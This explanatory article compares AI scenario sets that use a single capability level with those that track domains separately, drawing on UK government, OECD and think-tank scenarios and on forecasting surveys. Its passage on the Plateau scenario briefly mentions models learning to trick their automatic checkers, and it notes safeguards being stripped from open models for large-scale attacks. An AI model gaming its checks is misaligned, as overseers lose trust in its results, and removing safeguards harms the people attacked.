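# Single capability level versus uneven domain-by-domain progress in AI scenarios

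## One capability level or several separate tracks

An AI scenario describes one way artificial intelligence (AI) could develop and what would follow for work, security and politics. Governments, research institutes and AI companies usually write a handful at a time and test their plans against each one. They have to decide how capable AI becomes in each scenario, and the way they represent capability determines which futures the set can include. Some use a single overall level, which rises quickly in one scenario and slowly in another. Others track coding, science, persuasion, robotics and agency (the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without supervision) separately, so AI can be far along in one field and have barely started in another.

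### Scenarios, forecasts and the terms for capability

A scenario supposes that certain things happen and traces the consequences, whereas a forecast gives an event a probability or a date. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test policies against. It does not assess how likely each one is, and it expects the real future to mix elements of all five.

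One argument for using scenarios is that AI forecasts have often been poor. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that promotes scenario planning for AI governance, points to a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, experienced forecasters and subject experts debated the risks from AI for months, but their views did not converge. Convergence Analysis still treats the two methods as complementary. Scenarios help planners find the questions worth forecasting, and forecasts help them choose a plan when none works in every scenario. A scenario can therefore be worth including even if it is less likely than the others, provided it is plausible and internally consistent. Omitting a plausible future from the whole set is a worse fault, because nobody will have tested a plan against it.

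Convergence Analysis describes a scenario as a combination of parameters, each set to a particular value. Capability is hard to leave out, since the number of jobs AI displaces and the damage a malicious user can do with it both depend on what the systems can do. The Government Office for Science puts capability first among its six critical uncertainties and asks how rapidly AI will improve and in which domains it will match or exceed humans. A scenario can answer the first question with a single number, but it can answer the second that way only if each capability level comes with a fixed list of what AI can do.

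A capability level is a single number, or rung on a ladder, that describes how capable AI is overall. One of the clearest examples is a chart in *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read series of essays. It puts GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler, GPT-3 at the level of an elementary schooler and GPT-4 at the level of a smart high schooler, then extends the line up to an automated AI researcher. A capability track, by contrast, is the path of AI performance over time in one domain, such as coding or robotics. Many scenario sets also have a pace parameter, a single setting that makes every capability arrive sooner or later.

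Researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems, to place AI on a level or a track. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, cites a popular benchmark of more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems. Some fields suit automatic scoring far better than others. A computer can check whether an answer is right in a verifiable domain, such as much of mathematics and programming, but it can't do so for a business strategy, whose results take years to come in.

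Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's strengths and weaknesses compared with the human pattern. The comparison is part of the definition, because people are uneven too. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turn it into arithmetic. For each task i they take the system's score x_i, subtract the human average μ_i and divide by the human standard deviation σ_i:

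z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the z_i across all tasks, after extreme values are capped so that one superhuman result does not dominate the rest. A system scores zero if it is equally far below people on every task, or equally far above them on every task. In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored two standard deviations above the human average on contest mathematics and one below it on visual puzzles, though its successor closed much of that gap.

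People define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full breadth of human ability, in several ways. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner observes that definitions have slid over the years from AI that can do everything a human can do to AI that can do just about all cognitive tasks, leaving out physical work. Morris and colleagues define AGI using a capability floor, the level a system reaches in every domain, and spikes, the domains in which it is far above that floor. They equate the degree of AGI with the height of the floor, but warn that anyone who tracks only the floor can miss the spikes.

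### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

People noticed the unevenness long before they called it jagged. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult performance at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* describes the kind of experience behind it. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Animals have had perhaps a billion years to perfect seeing and moving,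 whereas abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so it seems hard to us only because we are still bad at it.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replies that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, but AI researchers ignore most of those that are easy for both people and machines (judging how bright an image is) or hard for both (predicting stock prices). Excluding these tasks creates a negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines. As a counterexample, Narayanan cites recognising objects in images, a standard illustration of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, quickly made AI good at it.

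This seriously undermines the paradox as a rule for predicting which capability comes next. It does not affect the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for humans correlates weakly at best with its difficulty for AI, which Erdil (2024) makes for the research group Epoch AI in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Narayanan and Erdil differ about the paradox, but a scenario author can conclude from either that human intuition about what is hard is a poor guide to the order in which AI capabilities will arrive.

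The word "jagged" came into use through an experiment on office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) first circulated as a Harvard working paper in September 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group realistic assignments and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On a set of 18 product-development tasks, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced results that were 40% higher in quality. On a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes, 84.5% of those without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 60 to 71% in the two groups with AI.

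The researchers described this as an irregular frontier, with some tasks inside it and others of seemingly similar difficulty outside. They designed the business case so that GPT-4 would fail on it, so the experiment cannot show how common such tasks are. It does show that skilled professionals, working on material from their own trade, did not reliably notice whether a task was inside or outside the frontier.

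### Why one level fixes the order of events

Ten years after *Mind Children*, Moravec illustrated the single-level view in an article in a journal of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He compared human competence to a landscape and computer performance to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks.

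In symbols, the water is a capability level θ(t), which depends on time t, and the height of each place is a threshold b_i. AI reaches milestone i at the first moment t_i when

θ(t) ≥ b_i

Suppose milestone 1 has a lower threshold than milestone 2, so that b_1 < b_2. Whenever the level θ is at or above b_2, it is also above b_1. Milestone 1 therefore cannot come later than milestone 2, though both may arrive at once if θ jumps. This holds whether or not θ rises smoothly. Speeding θ up, slowing it down or stalling it can change the dates or keep some milestones from ever arriving, but it cannot reverse their order.

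A single capability level is compatible with jaggedness, which people on both sides tend to overlook. An author who believes that AI will master theorem proving decades before housework only has to give housework a much higher threshold. The model does rule out AI mastering tasks in a different order in different scenarios. A scenario author therefore has to set the thresholds correctly in advance, and Moravec's own map of them has already had trouble. It puts social interaction as high as locomotion, yet Toner said in 2025 that AI was already very good at building relationships with individual people through text. A defender of the map could reasonably place conversation by text lower and handling a roomful of people higher, but that would be revising the map after the event.

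With separate tracks, each domain d has its own level, θ_d(t), and AI reaches a milestone in that domain when θ_d(t) passes the milestone's threshold. Milestones within one domain still arrive in order of their thresholds, so simple programming comes before expert programming. Milestones in different domains can arrive in any order. Three milestones in three domains have six possible orders, and ten milestones in ten domains have more than 3.6 million. On the definition by the floor, AGI arrives when the last domain reaches human level.

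An intermediate form is easy to mistake for separate tracks. The chart shows a line for each domain, each with its own shape, but one pace parameter drives them all. Let s(t) be the shared clock of progress, which runs faster in a fast scenario, and let each track be a fixed increasing function of it, θ_d(t) = f_d(s(t)). Each milestone then corresponds to one reading of the clock. These readings behave like the thresholds b_i, and s(t) behaves like θ(t), so the order of milestones is as fixed as in Moravec's flood, however many lines the chart has. The main OECD scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) come close to this form because they keep the relative rates of progress near current trends, though the paper also includes variants that depart from it.

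An invented example with three milestones shows the difference. The milestones are AI that programs as well as an expert, AI that can shift the opinions of millions of people, and robots that do ordinary housework unsupervised. Their thresholds are 20, 30 and 60 points, and every level starts at 0. The table gives the number of years until each milestone.

| Scenario | Expert coding | Mass persuasion | Household robots |
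|---|---|---|---|
| One level, 5 points a year | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| One level, 10 points a year | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Linked tracks (coding 10, persuasion 5, robotics 4 points a year) | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| The same linked tracks at half pace | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Separate tracks (coding 4, persuasion 15, robotics 6) | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Separate tracks (coding 5, persuasion 5, robotics 20) | 4 | 6 | 3 |

In the first four rows, coding comes first and robots last, although the dates for robots range from 6 years to 30. Linking the tracks changes the spacing, so that persuasion trails coding by a factor of three instead of by half, but changing the pace parameter does not alter that ratio. The order changes only in the last two rows. A government that had prepared with the first four would have considered slow and fast progress, but not a world in which mass persuasion arrives three years before expert coding, or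 one in which robots enter homes while programmers are still better than AI.

Toner argues that such worlds should be taken seriously because the order in which capabilities arrive affects who loses work or gains power first and who is in a position to manage the situation. These people in turn influence how AI develops next. She says the space of possible futures "explodes" if one takes jaggedness seriously.

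The practical objection to separate tracks is that they multiply the number of scenarios, and a ministry cannot read even thirty. In a study of EU competition law reviewed by Convergence Analysis, Hua and Belfield treat capability as a single parameter with three possible values, and their full set of parameters already allows 486 combinations. They gave up on combinations and mostly examined one parameter at a time. Replacing the capability parameter with three tracks of three values each would raise the total to 4,374, and nine tracks would raise it to more than three million.

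The example suggests that extra tracks are more useful when milestones have similar thresholds. If tracks advance at steady rates from zero, the milestone with the higher threshold is reached first only if its track is faster by more than the ratio of the two thresholds. Persuasion, with a threshold of 30 points against coding's 20, has to advance more than one and a half times as fast as coding to come first. Robots, at 60 points, have to advance more than three times as fast. If the speeds of different domains rarely differ by a factor of three, an author loses little by assuming that robots come after coding, but a much smaller difference could reverse the order of coding and persuasion.

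## Scenarios that use one capability level

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that scenario writers typically distinguish a slow takeoff, in which AI improves continuously and in plain view, from a fast takeoff, in which sudden gains outrun what outsiders can observe. Both terms describe how fast AI improves but don't specify what it becomes good at. Three recent scenario sets describe coding, science and robots in far more detail, but all three still offer users a single choice between slower and faster progress.

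### The UK's five futures and three capability scores

The Government Office for Science scores each of the five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* from 1 to 5 on six axes. The capability score describes the most capable general-purpose systems of 2030. At 1, constraints have slowed progress, and AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones, is not fully reliable and does not keep learning after deployment. At 5, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, learns from its mistakes and produces breakthrough ideas. The office chose 1 and 5 as the limits of what is plausible by 2030, so even a score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026, when it published the scenarios.

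| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

No scenario scores 2 or 4 on capability. The four scenarios below Take-Off form two pairs with equal capability, which is the best feature of the design because it shows readers how much depends on factors other than capability. Defenders generally keep pace with AI-assisted attackers in Slow Burn, but attackers usually have the advantage in Open Frontier, partly because anyone can download powerful models and remove their safeguards. Unemployment is stable in Augmented Growth but reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy, although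 AI systems can do the same things in both.

An annex describes the three capability trajectories behind the scores. The office calls them a slowdown, a continuation and a take-off relative to current trends, and each covers a whole range of abilities.

| | Trajectory 1 (score 1) | Trajectory 2 (score 3) | Trajectory 3 (score 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Beats experts; writes nearly all code; does jobs that take a person days | Far ahead of experts; writes all code; does jobs that take a person a month or more | Substantial advantage over people; pursues goals over any length of time |
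| Scientific insight | Supports many advances; few novel ideas | Several important insights in fields such as biotechnology and energy | Decades of breakthroughs within years |
| Social skill | Basic understanding of people; weaker than skilled humans at negotiating | Keeps up working relationships, for example by email | Maintains lasting relationships and an evolving identity |
| Continual learning | Basic, and retains little | Improves through stored knowledge and fairly regular retraining | Learns continuously |
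| Robotics | Repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories | Some tasks among people, but rare outside industry | Complex tasks in changing surroundings, across many industries |
| AI research | Speeds it up | Automates much of it, with diminishing returns | Automates it, which sets off rapid self-improvement |

Every row improves from left to right, and all the rows improve together. These are linked tracks, so the order of milestones is fixed.

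The systems in these descriptions are nonetheless very uneven. At the lowest score, AI beats experts at software engineering and cybersecurity, while skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and sensitive judgement calls. The office calls progress "jagged" in its introduction and cites Toner on how this complicates simple linear stories. A capability score of 1 is therefore a label for one of the set's three uneven profiles, not a measure of AI's average ability.

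Trajectory 1 comes close to combining superhuman coding with the robots of 2025, since AI outperforms expert programmers and robots do repetitive work in factories. But the set has no scenario in which AI fully automates its own research, as in Take-Off, while robots remain confined to factories, and none in which robots work in many industries while AI still can't finish a month-long software project. These missing scenarios might not change employment much by 2030, because even in Take-Off, jobs with a large physical or face-to-face component hold up comparatively well. They matter more after 2030, because in its outlook to 2040 for both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the office expects rapid scientific discovery to make the large-scale automation of physical labour increasingly likely. The set has no scenario for planners who doubt that scientific progress will carry over to robots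 that quickly.

The evidence for the trajectories is also uneven. One source is the time horizon, a measure from the research group METR. It gives the length of task that an AI completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. On software tasks it rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office warns that the measure comes from structured, checkable work and does not directly measure messier kinds, and it also relied on other sources and expert judgement. Still, "a continuation of current trends" has a fairly clear meaning for programming. Its meaning is much harder to specify for negotiation, where nobody has a comparable series to extend.

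### The health department's version

The office encourages policy teams to write versions of the scenarios for their own sectors, and its report includes an example from the Department of Health and Social Care. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, instead of treating capability as an uncertainty, and asked how the health and care system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It dropped the two scenarios with a capability score of 1 and extended the other three (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) further into the future to see how the system would cope with more extreme conditions.

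The department then reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties for its own purposes. For instance, it expanded adoption to include whether using AI builds the country's own capability or ties it to a supplier's platform, and global cooperation to include whether the UK builds its AI or buys it. The team looked at each scenario's effects on patients, the workforce, equity and the health and care systems, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector.

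Fixing the capability level makes sense for questions about procurement and regulation, because a department can then spend its workshop on its own decisions instead of arguing about the pace of AI. But the three remaining scenarios have scores of 3 and 5, and that difference matters a great deal for care work. In Trajectory 2, AI could plan a treatment and write the discharge letter, but robots are rare outside industry, so a person would still have to help the patient out of bed. In Trajectory 3, robots can do complex work in many industries. "High capability" alone does not determine how many care workers the country will need, so a department that fixes the level has to decide separately which abilities it is assuming.

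### Fast or gradual progress

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It arranges them by whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or several compete, and by whether capabilities progress quickly or gradually. In the fast case, AI-automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. In the gradual case, progress levels off and development shifts to narrower systems for particular applications.

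This variable ties breadth to speed by placing uneven progress in the gradual world. In the Plateau scenario, for example, models are excellent at coding and mathematics but will confidently say that bowling balls float. Accountants rely on specialised agents every day, while general-purpose agents struggle to navigate the web. The scenario attributes this unevenness to training with automatic checkers. Every domain needs its own checker, and the models often learn to trick it instead of mastering the task. But this mechanism doesn't require progress to be slow. Progress could be both fast and narrow if AI advanced rapidly where good checkers exist and lagged elsewhere.

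The parameters behind the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios left more room for uneven progress than the finished variable, which offers only "fast" or "gradual". In describing its method, the Centre explains that it began with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no value. Two are about capability. "Economically useful agents" means that AI can reliably carry out well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs. "Automated AI R&D" means that AI can make the whole process of AI research and development at least three times as fast. A yes for automated R&D and a no for useful agents would describe a conceivable world that neither "fast" nor "gradual" captures, in which AI triples the speed of AI research but still cannot be trusted with ordinary office administration.

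The Centre also discarded combinations in which rivalry between the United States and China escalates without automated research. It reasoned that AI would probably not become such a security priority without the exponential gains that automated research brings. This excludes an arms race over AI with one exceptional ability, such as a system that is far better than people at breaking into computer networks but contributes little to AI research. One ending of the Centre's own Plateau scenario makes that exclusion look doubtful. In it, a research collective strips the safeguards from a freely available model, and hackers use the model to launch attacks on a huge scale. The agents' insights may be shallow, but there are enough agents to overwhelm poorly protected systems, and relations between the major powers worsen.

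To make the scenarios comparable, the Centre drew a capability curve for each one using scores on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of seven machine-learning research problems. A score of 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The curves start at 0.75, the best AI score in 2024, and rise in steps of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones, with exceptions for events such as a major accident. The Centre presents these figures as illustrations, and they clearly show how the scenarios differ in AI research. It also drew curves for the computing power used in training, but none for persuasion, robotics or other fields of science.

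### Slow, moderate and rapid bundles

Economists have given survey respondents a similar choice. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes three degrees of progress by 2030 across research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, robots wash dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates their publishing contracts, and robots can help in any home or factory. A capability counts as achieved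 only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person at the task.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that reasonable people could expect slow progress in some capabilities and moderate or rapid progress in others. They then asked respondents to pick the scenario that "on balance" best represented their views.

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the 69 economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of being the closest match to the world in 2030 and the rapid scenario 14%, leaving 39% for the slow one. The combined figure for the moderate and rapid scenarios was similar across groups, at 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 55% among forecasters with a strong record and 59% among the general public.

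These are probabilities that a scenario will be the best match, so the chance that everything on the rapid list comes true could be far lower than 14%. A list of individually plausible achievements can be implausible as a whole. Asking for the closest match avoids this problem but can hide disagreement about particular domains. Suppose one economist expects AI to surpass every freelance programmer while robots can only unload dishwashers in some homes. Another expects capable robots in every home and factory, with AI managing only half of the day-long programming jobs. Both could reasonably choose "moderate", and the survey would count them as agreeing, although neither expects the scenario as described and the first expects disruption in offices while the second expects it in warehouses and kitchens.

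Assuming the rapid scenario, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' study forecast annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, compared with 2.5% without that assumption, and a fall in labour force participation from 62.6% to 55%. The economists were very unsure, with an 80% range for growth of 1% to 7%. One of the study's main results is that disagreement among experts came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about the pace of AI progress. But the three bundles measure only pace. If two experts have different mixtures of abilities in mind when they read "rapid", their disagreement about capability will look like disagreement about economics. The detailed descriptions should limit this, since everyone read the same list, but some room for it remains because a scenario only has to be the best match, not an exact one.

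*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey that asked the Institute's standing expert panel about the rapid scenario again, and also about AGI. Its definition of AGI is close to a capability floor. A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with 2050 as the median year if so. If AI lagged in just one of these occupations, that would be enough to delay AGI, but it would hardly affect which scenario fits best. Clumsy robots count against the rapid scenario but not against AGI, because the AGI definition covers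 only non-physical tasks.

### Two ladders of AI progress

AI companies have their own capability scales. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was using a five-level scale to describe its progress. The levels are, in order, chatbots, which can hold a conversation; reasoners, which can solve problems at a human level; agents, which can act on a user's behalf; innovators, which can help with invention; and organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI told its staff that it was on the first level and close to the second.

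Each rung of OpenAI's ladder names a different kind of ability, so the ladder implies that AI will act on its own before it helps to invent things. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not fit that order. It cannot hold a conversation or carry out everyday tasks, yet the Government Office for Science counts narrow systems of this kind among those that have already enabled scientific breakthroughs. OpenAI could fairly answer that its ladder is meant for general-purpose systems. But a general-purpose model might also produce original proofs or promising drug candidates on request and still be too unreliable to leave alone for a week. The ladder has no rung for a model that is an innovator but not an agent. It also leaves out robotics, so an AI that could run a software company would reach the top rung whether robots were still at their 2025 level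 or far better.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and other researchers at Google DeepMind, instead uses a grid of performance and generality. The performance levels above "no AI" are emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), competent (at least the median skilled adult), expert (the 90th percentile), virtuoso (the 99th) and superhuman (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow or general. The researchers classified AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI and ChatGPT as emerging general AI. They put autonomy on a separate scale because a system's freedom depends partly on how people choose to use it.

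The grid can therefore show a superhuman coding program alongside a mediocre general assistant, which OpenAI's ladder cannot. It has trouble showing uneven abilities within one general system, because the system's level depends on its performance on most cognitive tasks, and it may be much better at some of them. A model that codes better than any human and does most other cognitive work at the level of the median professional counts as competent, and so does a model that negotiates better than any human and codes like the median programmer. Physical tasks do not count towards the level, so progress in robotics does not affect it. The researchers warned that AI that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous, but on their grid it can share a cell with AI that acquired the two abilities in the opposite order.

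## Scenarios that track capabilities separately

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives AI nine separate scores in every scenario of *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, whereas Google DeepMind's grid gives a general system one performance level. Hobbs and colleagues drafted the paper, which came out in February 2026 and uses information available up to October 2025. It contains four main scenarios, in which the nine scores rise together, and eight variants, in which some scores diverge from the rest.

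### Nine scores for each future

The scores come from the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales that computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed over five years. Each scale covers one broad human ability. Language, creativity and vision mean roughly what they do in everyday speech. Social interaction includes reading social cues and dealing with several people at once. Problem solving is multi-step reasoning with numbers, logic and other information. Metacognition and critical thinking is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and recognize what one doesn't know. Knowledge, learning and memory covers acquiring, storing and retrieving information. Physical manipulation is handling objects. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in natural surroundings, which draws on almost all the other abilities.

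Each scale in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages with Google Search, and at level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. A score is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. The OECD settled its ratings in November 2024, placing AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The table shows those ratings and the scores that Hobbs and colleagues chose for 2030.

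| Ability | Late 2024 | Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
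| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In Progress Stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but they need detailed prompting and review. In Progress Slows, AI is a useful assistant that can operate a computer for its user and complete well-defined jobs of hours or days. In Progress Continues, it finishes digital projects that would take a person about a month and learns on the job to some extent, while robots do some complex work outside factories and warehouses. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work, but robots still largely lag behind people except in roles they were developed for.

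Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. They interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, whose expectations for 2030 fell around the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. However, all nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

Averaging a column of the table would be a mistake. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so a 3 for language does not mean the same as a 3 for vision. The scores also describe the state of the art in each ability, which different systems may hold, so a column of fives would not prove that any one machine could do everything.

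The evidence is weakest at the top of the scales. Standard benchmarks often exist for the middle levels, but the OECD relied on experts' estimates for the higher ones. It had few formal tests of social interaction and creativity at any level. Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates therefore differ mostly at levels that nobody yet knows how to measure well.

### One pace for all nine abilities

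In the main scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the relative rates of progress on different abilities stay roughly in line with current trends, so a single pace parameter drives all nine tracks. At any pace, language reaches level 4 before problem solving, which reaches it before robotic intelligence.

The OECD had published only one set of ratings, which is not enough to establish the "current trends". It planned the first update for early 2026, too late for this paper. Hobbs and colleagues therefore inferred the relative speeds from benchmarks, published research and interviews, and they describe the resulting scores as hypothetical.

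The metacognition rating shows how much judgement this involved. The interviewed experts expected rapid progress in mathematics, programming and structured reasoning, and slower progress in physical skills, creativity, metacognition and long-range planning. Yet in Progress Continues, metacognition and problem solving each gain two levels, more than any of the other seven abilities. This is defensible, because the experts also expected AI agents to become much better at working independently in digital environments. But another team could have given metacognition a 3 based on the same interviews.

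### Eight variants that break the pattern

Each main scenario has two variants, in which some abilities can progress at a different pace from the rest. The arrows in the table point from the score in the main scenario to the score in the variant.

| Variant | Main scenario | Scores that change | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a Narrow Tool | Stalls | Problem solving 2 → 3 | Better coding, theorem-proving and diagnostic tools that cannot link tasks into a longer project |
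| Simple AI Agents | Stalls | Metacognition 2 → 3 | Agents that do simple computer tasks unaided, and harder ones in software, but have few new ideas |
| Simple Robots | Slows | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 2 → 3 | Robots that complete jobs of several steps despite clutter, bad weather or changing light |
| Socially-Limited AI | Slows | Social interaction 3 → 2 | Good analysis of social situations described in text, but poor handling of live groups |
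| Forgetful AI | Continues | Social interaction 3 → 2; problem solving 4 → 3; knowledge, learning and memory 4 → 3 | Creative work of many steps that fails when AI has to retain something new |
| Digital-Only AI | Continues | Vision 4 → 3; physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 3 → 2 | Long projects on a computer, but very little physical work |
| Artificial General Intelligence | Accelerates | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 4 → 5 | Human level on all nine scales |
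| Superintelligence | Accelerates | Physical manipulation and robotic intelligence 4 → 5; the other seven rise above 5 | Beyond the most capable people at most or all tasks |

Some of these variants differ in which capability advances first. A single capability level can't show that difference, however fast or slow progress is. In Narrow Tool, problem solving reaches level 3 while metacognition is still at 2, and in Simple AI Agents it is the other way round. A hospital in Narrow Tool might get better help with diagnoses but still need staff to manage every step of the paperwork. In Simple AI Agents, it could hand over some of the paperwork but would get no better help with diagnoses.

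Simple Robots and Digital-Only AI form a similar pair. In Simple Robots, robotic intelligence reaches level 3 before problem solving reaches level 4, whereas in Digital-Only AI, problem solving is at level 4 and robotic intelligence is still at its 2024 score. The difference would matter to a labour ministry deciding whom to retrain. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the nine indicators to occupations and finds that language and reasoning systems affect some occupations most, while robotics and machine vision affect others more. A ministry could apply that mapping to each variant and get two different lists of exposed workers, although the effects would also depend on adoption and regulation.

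Separate tracks need not be independent. In Forgetful AI, memory fails to advance, and social interaction and problem solving suffer too, because AI that cannot remember people or context does worse at both. By contrast, weak physical skills mainly limit applications that need them. Moving each score up or down at random would therefore produce many futures that make little sense.

The variants still make only small changes. Apart from Superintelligence, each changes at most three scores, by one level each. Both variants of Progress Accelerates raise scores, so no variant combines human-level reasoning with robots that are no better than in 2024. The UK's scenarios also leave out this combination. Progress Accelerates also has no version in which memory or social skill holds AI back, though Hobbs and colleagues list both among the main weaknesses of the systems they reviewed.

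Giving each of the nine capabilities a single score also hides uneven progress within it. Coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning have no scales of their own and fall largely under the problem-solving scale. In the Narrow Tool scenario, AI's problem-solving score rises to 3 as it improves at coding and mathematics, even though it generalises poorly beyond its training data. Persuasion, which draws on both language and social interaction, has no scale either. A reader worried about propaganda or cyberattacks would have to infer from general abilities what AI could do in each scenario.

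### Extrapolating the length of tasks

An annex to the paper follows seven narrower domains using the time horizon, METR's measure of task length. For each domain, Hobbs and colleagues take METR's estimate of the current length and of how many months it takes to double. They then vary the doubling time. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take

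T(n) = d(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

months. Progress Continues sets r at 1, so doublings come at a steady rate. Progress Slows sets it at 1.3 and Progress Accelerates at 0.9. In Progress Stalls, the length doubles once and then stays put.

For software, the starting length is 137 minutes and the doubling time is 7 months. At a steady rate, eight doublings take 56 months, roughly the time from the paper's October 2025 cut-off to mid-2030, and multiply the length by 256, to about 24 days. At r = 1.3, fewer than five doublings fit in the same period, and the length reaches just over 2 days.

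| Domain | Starting length | Months to double | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD-level science questions | 741 min | 2.5 | 1 day | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Mathematics problems | 119 min | 2.9 | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 min | 7 | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over 1 month |
| Driving without intervention | 93 min | 20 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |
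| Computer use | 1.8 min | 4 | 3 min | 3 hours | Over 1 month | Over 1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 min | 5 | 4 min | 1 hour | 14 days | Over 1 month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 min | 6 | 3 min | 1 hour | 2 days | Over 1 month |

The paper gives "1 month" for science under Progress Continues, which is less than its figure under Progress Slows. This looks like a misprint for "over 1 month", so the table uses that instead.

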